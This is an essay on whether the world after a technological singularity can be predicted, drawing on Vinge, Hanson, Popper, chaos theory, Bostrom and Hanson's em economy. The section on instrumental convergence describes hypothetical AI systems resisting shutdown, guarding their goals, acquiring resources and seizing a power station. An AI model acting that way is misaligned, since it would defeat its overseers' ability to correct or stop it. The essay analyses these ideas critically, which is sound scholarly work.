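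Power can also fall short, because it depends on the task as much as on the agent. No superintelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because good play by both sides always leads to a draw. Vinge once suggested that after a singularity, any goal would be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen replied with clear goals that look impossible for any mind, and Vinge agreed that several were good examples.

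The forecast would also fail if the opponent were equally strong. The high scores in the table come from the gap between the players, and when there is no gap the rating formula gives 0.5. If two equally strong superintelligences had opposed goals, an onlooker could predict neither the moves nor the winner. The reply therefore works best if one agent, or one group with a shared goal, is much stronger than everyone else.

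Chess is also more limited than the world. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The novice can set firm limits because the program acts only within a small part of a larger world that the novice understands. People would have no such vantage point on a superintelligence acting in the larger world. They might know that it would probably reach its goal without having a reliable list of the ways it might do so.

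### Goldfish, insects and general minds

Vinge relied less on proof than on his analogy with the lower animals, and in conversation he liked to use a goldfish as the example. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. If superhuman minds are as far above people as people are above goldfish, people will not understand them either.

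The analogy depends on why a goldfish can't predict people. It may fail simply because it is far less intelligent, in which case any large enough gap in intelligence would prevent prediction. Or it may lack a particular ability that people have, in which case people might be able to predict superhuman minds even if the gap were just as large.

In a 1998 critique of Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea of a single ranking in which no creature can understand one well above it. He argued that goldfish do not understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish general systems, which can express and work out a huge range of things, from narrow ones that cannot. People are general systems because they have human language, and even a very stupid computer program can be one, since it can handle almost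 anything that somebody explains to it in enough detail.

Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, added that the sciences of mind already give people the concepts to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds, and to ask which ones people would want to build and which would outcompete the others. Vinge's view implies that such work is futile. For that to be true, the world would have to produce creatures that nobody can now imagine before it had built much of the zoo, and those creatures would have to be the ones that matter. Hanson thought it more likely that foresight fades gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it usually does. He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him into thinking that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important.

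Damien Sullivan, who took part in the same discussions, turned this into a principle. He proposed that all undamaged human beings, and all other minds of a general kind, can comprehend the same range of things. He drew on the Church-Turing thesis, the idea that one simple type of computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has enough time and memory. On this view, a superhuman mind differs from a human one as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. The first has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are computers. Sullivan contrasted this with the difference in kind between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe that anything stands above people in that way. He conceded that if he was wrong, he might never know it.

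His principle is weaker than it seems, because being able to follow every step of a program does not guarantee understanding it. A clerk can carry out a program with pencil and paper, one instruction at a time, without any idea of what it is for. Sullivan also allowed for minds that think a thousand times faster than people do, and a person would need a thousand years to retrace one year of such a mind's thinking. People can often understand a result faster by looking for a shorter way to reach it, but they need to see the result first. A shared range of comprehension supports the hope that people could understand a superhuman mind's work once somebody explained it, but prediction has to happen before there is anything to explain.

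Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, accepted a more extreme version of the analogy, in which people are insects. Insects probably understand nothing, so it means little to say that they do not understand people. But they do have crude, built-in models of the world, and Finney thought that these work reasonably well on people at the level of detail the insects need. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, and since some humans do try to catch them, fleeing is the right response. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people throughout history without knowing anything about human culture. People might likewise predict the parts of a superhuman mind's behavior that affect their own lives, without understanding the rest of its mental life.

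Finney's argument is a good answer to the claim that a large gap rules out all prediction. It is less reassuring as a guide to what people could predict, because his examples are survivors. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, could presumably dodge a hand as well as any other butterfly, but it died out in the early 1940s after the city had built over most of its habitat. A butterfly's model of large animals includes nothing like a housing development, yet construction did the species more harm than collectors did.

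Insects also got their models from natural selection, over an enormous number of generations near large animals. People have no such history with superhuman minds, and may not have much time to develop one. In the interview with Orban, Vinge said even Old Stone Age hunters must have looked "preternaturally" fast and adaptable to the animals around them, which could adapt only by evolving.

### Vinge's answer to his critics

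In 1998 Hanson collected about a dozen commentaries on the singularity, including his own critique, and Vinge replied to each of them. Vinge noticed that most people he had talked to over the years doubted that anyone could build a machine as smart as a person, whereas these critics mostly doubted that a superhuman mind would be unknowable. He took Hanson's point to be that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against it. He still held the strong claim, that superhuman minds would be unknowable, as an intuition. He thought the mild form, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than past progress, was still very credible.

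He also said that a view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, just as human self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human head. Other processes, outside its awareness, would coordinate vast amounts of information. Such a creature would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It would be easier to imagine and talk to, but hardly easier to predict, because its best decisions would come from processes that neither it nor anyone else could observe directly.

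Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping clever people from thinking about what might come after a singularity, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that it would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff, where AI takes years or decades to go from human-level to far superhuman. That advice makes sense only if some speculations about superhuman minds are better than others, which is incompatible with strong unpredictability.

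Hanson took the reply as a retreat. He wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word for some reason, and Hanson found the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to. They still disagreed about the timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might become very hard to envision after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson thought Vinge had given no real analysis to support that claim. Nine days later, Hanson concluded more bluntly that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

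Vinge never gave up the intuition. He told Orban in 2008 that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, but added that the point might be moot if people became smarter on the way there. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point to him in 1982, at the conference where Vinge first used the word "singularity". Moravec agreed with everything except the word, because he thought the transition would be smooth and clear for anyone taking part, and he said, "I intend to ride that curve". A prediction horizon depends on the observer, so a forecaster whose mind improved along with the machines could push it back. That is of little use to people whose minds don't improve, or to anyone if the change takes a hundred hours, which Vinge found very scary but not absurd. He also doubted that someone who improved this way would be the same person at the end.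 In 1998 he wrote that a child includes the embryo it grew from, but that it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo.

These arguments leave unpredictability of means intact. An unaided person cannot reliably predict the moves of a much better player in a reasonably complex game, and the same should hold for a superhuman mind acting in the world. Strong unpredictability no longer has a proof and rests on an analogy and an intuition. Chess does not refute it, however, because a refutation would require a well-grounded prediction about the world after a singularity, such as those Bostrom offered in the same exchange.

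Weak unpredictability has a better case. People who forecast earlier technology could ask what they would do in the inventor's place, but that question is little use when the inventor is far smarter than they are. How much harder this makes forecasting depends on what we compare it with. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have imagined the twentieth, although the same species lived in both. That supports the idea that greater minds will have options people cannot conceive of, but it also shows how poor foresight was when everyone involved was human. If superhuman minds packed a thousand years of change into ten, the world at the end might be no harder to foresee than 1950 was in 950, but people would have to plan for changes that would arrive within their own lifetimes.

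## Do undiscovered knowledge and chaos put the future out of reach?

People failed to foresee much of history even when they didn't have to predict minds greater than their own. One explanation is that history depends on discoveries nobody has made at the time of the forecast. Another is that small errors in knowledge of the present can grow until a forecast is useless. If either problem ruled out all useful foresight, strong unpredictability would be true whether or not anyone built a superintelligence.

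### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper used the point about discoveries against "historicism", his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its underlying laws or patterns. Marx, for example, expected capitalism to break down and socialism to replace it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, works from the short version in the preface to Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which has five steps:

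1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history that works the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore, historicists are pursuing something that nobody can achieve.

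McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a logical proof and said he had worked one out elsewhere. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he did not publish the proof until 1982. In it, he concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that worked out on Monday what it would discover on Friday would have made the discovery on Monday.

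The proof does not rule out one predictor foreseeing another's results. A teacher who knows Pythagoras's theorem, for example, can predict what her pupils will work out next week. But nobody already knows what humanity as a whole has yet to discover, so Popper's limit applies to those discoveries. A superintelligence might foresee what human scientists were about to find, but the limit would still apply to its own discoveries.

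Popper also claimed to have ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and he accepted predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast that a particular tax cut, in an economy whose state is known precisely, will bring growth of 2 to 3 percent over the next 12 months, barring catastrophes. The argument therefore establishes strong unpredictability only if new knowledge would influence everything that matters after a singularity, and Popper never tried to show that it would.

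### The wheel and the prophet

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defended the second step with an example from Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realizes that by describing the wheel he has already invented it, so nobody will invent it in the future. According to *Secular Stories Part 3* in The North American Anglican, MacIntyre counted such conceptual innovation as one of four sources of "systematic unpredictability" in human affairs. Another is that people can't predict their own actions before deciding on them.

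MacIntyre's claim covers only radically new concepts. People could predict flying machines long before anybody built one, because they knew about birds and machines and could combine the two ideas. This restriction makes his claim more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can respond to any successful prediction of an invention by saying that the concept was not radically new.

Describing an invention is also only part of inventing it. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates the wheel to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building canals. The hard parts were thinking of connecting a rolling cylinder to a stable platform and making a wheel and axle that worked. Someone who described them perfectly in the Stone Age would have invented the concept long before carts existed, and anyone who understood the description could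 have made a reasonable guess about what carts would be good for. Much technological forecasting happens in this interval between an idea and its effects. For instance, the idea of a machine that designs better machines has been available at least since Good's 1965 paper.

MacIntyre went further and argued that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He relied on Alonzo Church's theorem that no single procedure can decide, for every formula in arithmetic, whether it has a proof. But a procedure can still work for some formulas. Even if nobody has ever added two particular 40-digit numbers, a schoolchild can be sure that the right answer has a proof and that somebody will find it as soon as anyone wants it.

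The physicist David Deutsch, following Popper, distinguishes prediction, which draws a conclusion from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is a prediction. noah's notes, a personal website, quotes his view that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", of anything that new knowledge will significantly affect. It adds that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, rather than thinking them unlikely. *The Principle of Optimism* applies the distinction to the fear that the world would become overcrowded if people stopped ageing. Although we can calculate what each extra person would need, we cannot know what they would discover.

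Deutsch's claim also covers probabilities, which goes further than Popper's argument requires and probably too far. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. The trials are supposed to produce new knowledge about whether each drug works. Yet a forecaster who gives every drug a 10 percent chance will be well calibrated and have an average Brier score of about 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Deutsch could reply that this is only a past trend, which will fail when somebody discovers a better way to choose drugs for testing. That limits how far ahead the forecast is useful, but investors and patients can still use it until then.

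### What people can know about discoveries they have not made

Philosophers, including Peter Urbach, have also challenged Popper's second step directly. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that the step is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If the term means knowledge that people don't have yet, then nobody has any of it, but this doesn't show that any unforeseen knowledge is coming. It is also true by definition that students don't know the answers to the exam questions they can't answer, but that doesn't mean the exam contains any such questions.

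Mises Wire accepts that unforeseen knowledge is probably coming, because so much has come before. This track record supports the second step better than logic does. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, gives the example of Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who dismissed speculation about atomic bombs and thought it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of atomic energy for people to tap. But a generalization from past surprises applies more strongly to some questions than to others. It gives forecasters good reason to be less confident about questions that depend heavily on discovery, but no reason to stop forecasting the others.

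Forecasters can often predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution themselves. Mises Wire points out that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. Rescher explains this by a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who estimates that a tree is 25 feet tall will be more confident that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards. A forecaster can likewise be more confident that doctors will be able to treat a disease in 2050 than that they will use a particular molecule. The vaguer forecast can still be more useful. A pension fund, for example, has more need to know how long people will live than which drugs they will take.

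People can also know the limits on an invention before anyone makes it. By the 1850s, physicists building on Sadi Carnot's work knew that a heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − C/H of its heat into work, where H is the temperature of its heat source and C that of its surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins, the limit is one half. The same limit applied to the engine Rudolf Diesel built some forty years later, although none of those physicists could have designed it. Such a forecast could fail if the physics were wrong, but it does not depend on guessing what inventors will think of.

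### How errors grow in a weather forecast

According to McDonough, Popper accepted the second step partly because he thought the world was more like clouds than clocks. A clock is an orderly mechanism whose faults anyone can trace, while a cloud seems to have no dependable order. Chaos theory makes this contrast less clear, because a chaotic system can follow exact rules, as a clock does, and still be as hard to forecast as a cloud.

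The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos in 1961 while simulating weather on a computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places although the computer used six. The new run looked like the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month they lost all resemblance. Both runs followed the same rules and involved no chance, so the whole difference came from the missing decimals.

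If errors double every d days, an error that starts at size e₀ grows after t days to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless when the error is as large as E, the ordinary difference between two days picked at random from the same season. That happens after

T = d × log₂(E/e₀)

If errors double every two days, making measurements ten times more accurate divides e₀ by ten and extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. The table also gives the gains for a doubling time of five days.

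| Improvement in measurements | Extra days if errors double every 2 days | Extra days if errors double every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 | 100 |

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting one more year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate, whether a weather office or a superintelligence made the forecast.

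The doubling time has to come from evidence because, as Lorenz (1975) noted, the theory guarantees that predictability will eventually decay but doesn't give the rate. Researchers got their first estimates from very simple models. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a first-generation computer model, reported in 1966, in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later tested the limits in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* by comparing a European center's forecasts for 100 consecutive days with one another and with the weather that followed. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

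The formula suggests that better instruments can always extend the forecast, but Lorenz also proposed a theory in which they cannot. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that the theory covers flows in which small-scale errors double faster than large-scale ones and then spread to larger scales. Measuring ever smaller features then adds less and less time. If the first halving of the smallest detectable feature added 24 hours to the forecast, the next 12, the next 6 and so on, infinitely many halvings would add only 48 hours. This finite sum limits how far ahead a forecast can reach, and the same kind of sum makes a hyperbolic growth curve reach infinity on a definite date.

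Researchers still disagree about how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports skillful forecasts to at least 33 days, more than twice the usual limit. These were hindcasts, meaning forecasts of past weather, and the researchers reduced the error by adjusting the starting conditions, which nobody could do before the weather had happened. The gains were smaller when they used one AI weather model's improved starting conditions in another model, so some of the gains probably came from correcting the first model's biases. Researchers also dispute whether AI weather models reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors at all, the problem that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) is named after. If small errors grow too slowly in a model, the atmosphere will seem more predictable than it is.

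### Why seasons stay predictable

Berlin will be warmer in July 2040 than in January 2040, although nobody can say today whether it will rain there on 10 July. The tilt of the Earth's axis gives Berlin more sunlight in July, and errors in measuring today's weather do not affect the tilt. Chaos makes the weather vary within a range that is largely determined by sunlight.

Average temperatures also vary less than daily ones. Suppose daily temperatures typically differ from the seasonal normal by 3°C, and each day's difference is independent of the others. The average for 30 days will then typically differ from normal by 3/√30, or about 0.5°C. Real warm spells last several days, so monthly averages vary more than this, but still less than daily temperatures.

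*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that when forecasters can no longer predict the weather on individual days, they can still predict changes in the odds of broad outcomes, such as the chance that a season's rainfall will exceed some threshold. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists slow-changing conditions that give forecasters useful information for weeks or months, including sea temperature, soil moisture and snow cover.

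Predictability dips between weather and climate timescales, in the period from about two weeks to two months ahead that forecasters call a "predictability desert". Today's weather is a poor guide to conditions that far ahead, and slowly changing conditions are not yet a reliable one. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that AI weather models do badly in this period largely because their training rewards them for predicting fine details that nobody can predict so far ahead. They trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. It did about as well overall as the leading physics-based system, and better on several measures for the fifth and sixth weeks.

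Human affairs, like climate, are sometimes easier to predict in outline than in detail. In May 1943 the British and American leaders set a target date of 1 May 1944 for invading France. Somebody who knew the plan could have forecast an invasion in 1944 with fair confidence, but not that it would begin on 6 June, because bad weather delayed it by a day at the last moment. The comparison with climate is reassuring only while the slow conditions stay the same or change foreseeably. Climate scientists have to make their forecasts conditional on how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends partly on what people invent. Chaos is then no longer the main obstacle, and Popper's argument applies again.

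### How faster discovery would shorten the horizon

Neither argument is specific to a singularity. Both applied in 1900, when people could not foresee the next half-century's discoveries or the next month's weather, and both apply in the same way to 2030. By themselves, they imply that foresight fades gradually the further ahead people look, into something like Hanson's "fog of possibilities". Foresight would hit a wall at a particular date only if something changed at that date.

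Faster discovery would not bring the limit that chaos sets on weather forecasts any closer, because it would not make air move faster. It might even lengthen forecasts by improving the instruments. But in Popper's argument, the limit on prediction depends on how much people discover, so faster discovery brings it closer in calendar time.

Suppose forecasts on some question stay useful until people have made 20 years' worth of discoveries at today's pace. If discovery runs s times faster, the forecasts last 20/s years, which is two years at ten times the pace and about ten weeks at a hundred times. Now suppose discovery continues at today's pace until it suddenly speeds up on a date that forecasters know in advance. The table shows how far past that date their forecasts stay useful, depending on how long before it they are made.

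| Years until the speed-up | View past the date without a speed-up | With a tenfold speed-up | With a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days |
| 10 | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 15 years | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| 0 | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |

Without a speed-up, the horizon moves forward by a year every year, as a weather forecaster's horizon moves forward by a day every day. With a hundredfold speed-up, forecasters who wait 15 years see the horizon move forward by less than eight weeks. To them it would look much like Vinge's wall, fixed to one event and hardly moving as they approached it. A very large number of ordinary scientists working very fast would have the same effect, so the calculation does not depend on machines that people cannot understand.

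If discovery sped up greatly, forecasters could not answer questions that depend on new discoveries, but Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines would still hold. The loss of predictability would be abrupt only if the speed-up were sudden. If discovery took 30 years to reach ten times today's pace, the period over which forecasts stay reliable would shrink gradually, and forecasters would have time to notice that their forecasts were going out of date sooner.

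Discovery is also unlikely to speed up equally in every field. Mathematicians need little besides thought and computing power, so faster minds could greatly shorten the time that forecasts about mathematics stay useful. But a medical trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, even if its designers thought faster. Unless researchers find a reliable substitute for such trials, forecasts about medicine should stay useful for longer than those about mathematics.

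## What can be said about the world after a singularity?

In the 1998 exchange with Vinge, Bostrom made predictions about the world after a singularity, although strong unpredictability implies that nobody can. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behavior predictable. He also thought the world would probably settle into one of a few final states, depending on whose values came to dominate. In the same exchange, Michael Nielsen proposed starting from what no mind can do. Later writers have added predictions from decision theory and economics.

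### Destinations without routes

The case for expansion is that nearly every large project can use more matter and energy, most of which is in space. At half the speed of light, a wave of colonization would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years. Superintelligent minds would not expand this way if they had no use for the extra resources, or preferred to make better use of what they had. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called this alternative an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. People outside would soon be unable to follow events inside it, partly because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, but they might still measure its coarse physical properties. In an outward explosion, people would have to compete with the machines for resources and would probably lose.

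Astronomers have seen no such wave of colonization coming from anywhere else. Vinge suggested that alien civilizations might be too strange for people to interact with, but Bostrom disagreed because a colonizing civilization would be noticeable however strange its thoughts were. The lack of sightings doesn't settle whether Bostrom was right about expansion, since superintelligences may stay at home or nobody within view may have built one.

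Bostrom's prediction about values was more ambitious. A superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world to suit its values, and he saw no reason for it to change the most fundamental ones. Since people will build it, they can influence those values. He therefore proposed listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and working out which arrangement of the world would most fully satisfy each one. He called this the track hypothesis because events that start along one track follow it to the end.

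Suppose the list has ten values and a forecaster cannot tell which will win. A forecaster who gives each track a 10 percent chance has ruled out every world that is not at the end of a track, including one much like today's, even though the equal odds look like an admission of ignorance. Working out where a track ends may also be hard, as Bostrom admitted. Nobody knows, for example, what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure or what living in it would feel like.

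The list is short only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom treated failure as a serious mistake that builders might avoid. By 2012 he argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a failure could put the world on any of a practically endless number of tracks. The hypothesis also holds only if one set of values wins. If several powers with opposed values keep one another in check, the world may stay far from anyone's ideal, and a forecaster has to fall back on economic rationality, which can help predict how the powers will trade and compete but not what they want.

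In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom argued that some distant outcomes are easier to foresee than the path to them, much as Yudkowsky could expect to reach the airport without knowing the route. He sorted humanity's possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau near the present level, and a "posthuman" condition with far greater abilities or much longer lives. The chance that humanity has at some point died out or become posthuman can only rise over time. If the chance of one or the other happening were 1 percent in every century, the chance of avoiding both for 100,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

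This calculation assumes that the 1 percent figure does not fall over time. A stable world government that permanently suppressed dangerous technology could bring it close to zero, and humanity might then stay on its plateau for a very long time. The forecast also groups extinction with a posthuman future, although the two outcomes are very different and people most want to know which one will happen.

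In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that it is hard to see past Vinge's horizon, but argued that people can still reason about what follows a singularity, just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having been there. Physicists can do this because they have a theory of gravity that they have tested many times outside black holes. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of superintelligent minds. Kurzweil's own forecasts relied heavily on trends in computing power, which is closer to extrapolation than to deriving predictions from a theory.

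### Means that suit almost any goal

One candidate for such a theory starts from what is useful to an agent whatever its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Even a robot built only to win at chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would try to get more computing power to improve its play. It would also protect its goal from changes, since it would win fewer games if it came to pursue something else.

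Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means make success more likely for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, improving technology and acquiring resources. If he is right, a forecaster can predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its final goals, which would remove the biggest obstacle to predicting results. The thesis would also supply the missing reason for his wave of colonization.

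Bostrom warned that this would not make a superintelligence's behavior easy to predict, because it might pursue the same means in ways people would never think of. A forecaster who expects it to acquire resources doesn't know whether it will buy them, invent a substitute or take them by force.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. If the agent faces a single choice among options whose results are certain, it has no tendency, since each option is equally likely to be its favorite. In more complicated cases, Gallow found some biases. The agent leans toward options that leave less to chance, partly because a gamble averages good results with bad ones and so is seldom the best option on a long list. It also leans toward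 keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and toward choices that leave it more options later.

A small example illustrates the last of these biases. One door leads to a single room, and another to a corridor with three rooms. If the agent's favorite room is equally likely to be any of the four, the agent will take the corridor three times out of four. But Gallow found no general bias toward self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

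Knowing an agent's bias also helps little in predicting what it will do when it has many options. Suppose that seizing a power station is one of 1,000 things an agent could do next, and that instrumental reasoning makes it ten times as likely as each of the others. The chance is then 10 in 1,009, or about 1 percent. That estimate is useful for assessing risk, but it doesn't justify predicting that the agent will seize the station.

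Defenders of the thesis can reply that nobody will choose an AI system's desires at random. A company that wants a machine to carry out long and difficult projects will try to give it long-term goals, and most plans for achieving such goals fail if the machine is switched off halfway. This is a good reply, but it makes the thesis less attractive, because the forecaster again needs to know something about the goals, or at least about how the builders chose them.

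### An economy of copied brains

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to describe a world after a singularity. Its premise is that engineers learn to scan a human brain cell by cell and run a working model of it on a computer. Hanson calls the result an em, short for emulation. An em remembers the scanned person's life and can do the same work, but its owner can copy it, pause it or run it faster. Hanson assumes that this happens before anyone builds equally capable AI by other means, and that engineers at first understand the models too poorly to change them much. He then applies standard economics and findings from psychology, physics and other fields to this scenario, assuming that supply and demand still work as they do now.

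For example, Hanson predicted that wages would fall to about the cost of keeping a worker running. Suppose the hardware to run an em rents for one dollar an hour, and an hour of the em's work sells for ten. Anyone can profit by copying the em, so people keep making copies until the extra labor drives the price of its work down to almost one dollar. Copying also favors the best worker for each job, and Hanson expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Many would be short-lived copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then ended or retired to a slower speed.

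A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, so a tenth of a second to an em would be a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary clock. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so two ems more than 15 kilometers apart would have to wait longer than that for each other's replies. Hanson therefore expected ems to crowd into a few dense cities.

Hanson also forecast that the economy would double about once a month. This figure may come from his earlier work on economic growth. Hutter quotes Hanson's 2008 estimates of how long the economy took to double in each era. The last two rows of the table extend these estimates by assuming that the next speed-up will be as large as one of the previous two.

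| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next era, with the smaller speed-up | 3 months | 60 times |
| Next era, with the larger speed-up | 20 days | about 280 times |

An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. People could no longer compete for jobs, but $10,000 in investments that kept pace with the economy would become about $41 million in that year. People without property would get nothing from this growth unless somebody chose to support them. Hanson thought the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though to a typical em it would feel like one or two thousand years.

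The forecast of the growth rate is the weakest of these, because it extrapolates from two speed-ups and implies that factories and power stations can build copies of themselves within weeks. The wage forecast is better founded, because it assumes only cheap copying, competition and owners who are free to make unlimited copies. Hanson knew that a government could prevent the fall in wages by limiting copying.

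Critics mostly attacked the assumption that ems would stay so human. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that owners would copy the most docile people and treat the ems as slaves. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that firms running brains as software would soon alter them, for instance to make them enjoy work. Hanson answered such objections by arguing that brains are too tangled for more than small adjustments early on. That may be right, but the forecast has little room for error, because researchers running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years of their own time in every calendar year to learn how to make larger adjustments.

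The order of events now looks like a bigger problem. Companies built today's most capable AI systems by training networks on data, without scanning brains. This doesn't prove the book's forecasts wrong, because they are conditional on ems, but only some of them are still useful. The arguments about wages and the speed of light apply to any software worker that its owner can copy. The chapters on em friendship, religion and love depend on the workers having human minds, so they are little help in predicting a world where the workers don't.

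A forecast as detailed as Hanson's will also be wrong in places. If each of ten independent claims has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 percent. This is not an objection to the method, because each claim can still be far better than treating all the alternatives as equally likely.

### Limits on every mind

Michael Nielsen, the physicist who gave Vinge examples of impossible goals in 1998, suggested that forecasters work out what would remain impossible after a singularity. Even if a superintelligence could do everything the laws of physics allow, people would still have a great deal to learn about what those laws allow. For example, relativity implies that anybody who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think both are impossible. In 1982 two groups used physics known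 since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Like Carnot's limit on heat engines, these limits also apply to machines that nobody has designed yet.

However, many physical limits are very loose. Hutter thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense of infinite progress in finite time. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world.

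Mathematics provides some much tighter limits. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that nobody can break a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, matches the message in length and is never used again. One key might turn a six-letter cipher text into "ATTACK", while another, equally likely, turns it into "RETIRE". Even a superintelligence could not tell from the cipher text which was sent, because it doesn't contain that information. A superintelligence could steal the key or guess the message from other evidence. But a person who encrypts a letter this way today and destroys the key can be confident that nobody will ever read it from the cipher text alone. That is a well-grounded and useful prediction about the world after a singularity, so strong unpredictability is false. A defender could retreat to the narrower claim that nothing useful can be known about how people will live, which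 this example does not refute.

Nielsen's most specific example was Succinct Circuit Value, a problem in computer science. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, each of which combines one or two yes-or-no signals into another. The output is easy to compute given all the gates and inputs. In the succinct version, the solver gets only a short program that describes any gate on request. A program that fits on a few pages can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ gates. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would need about 20 million years to work through the gates one by one.

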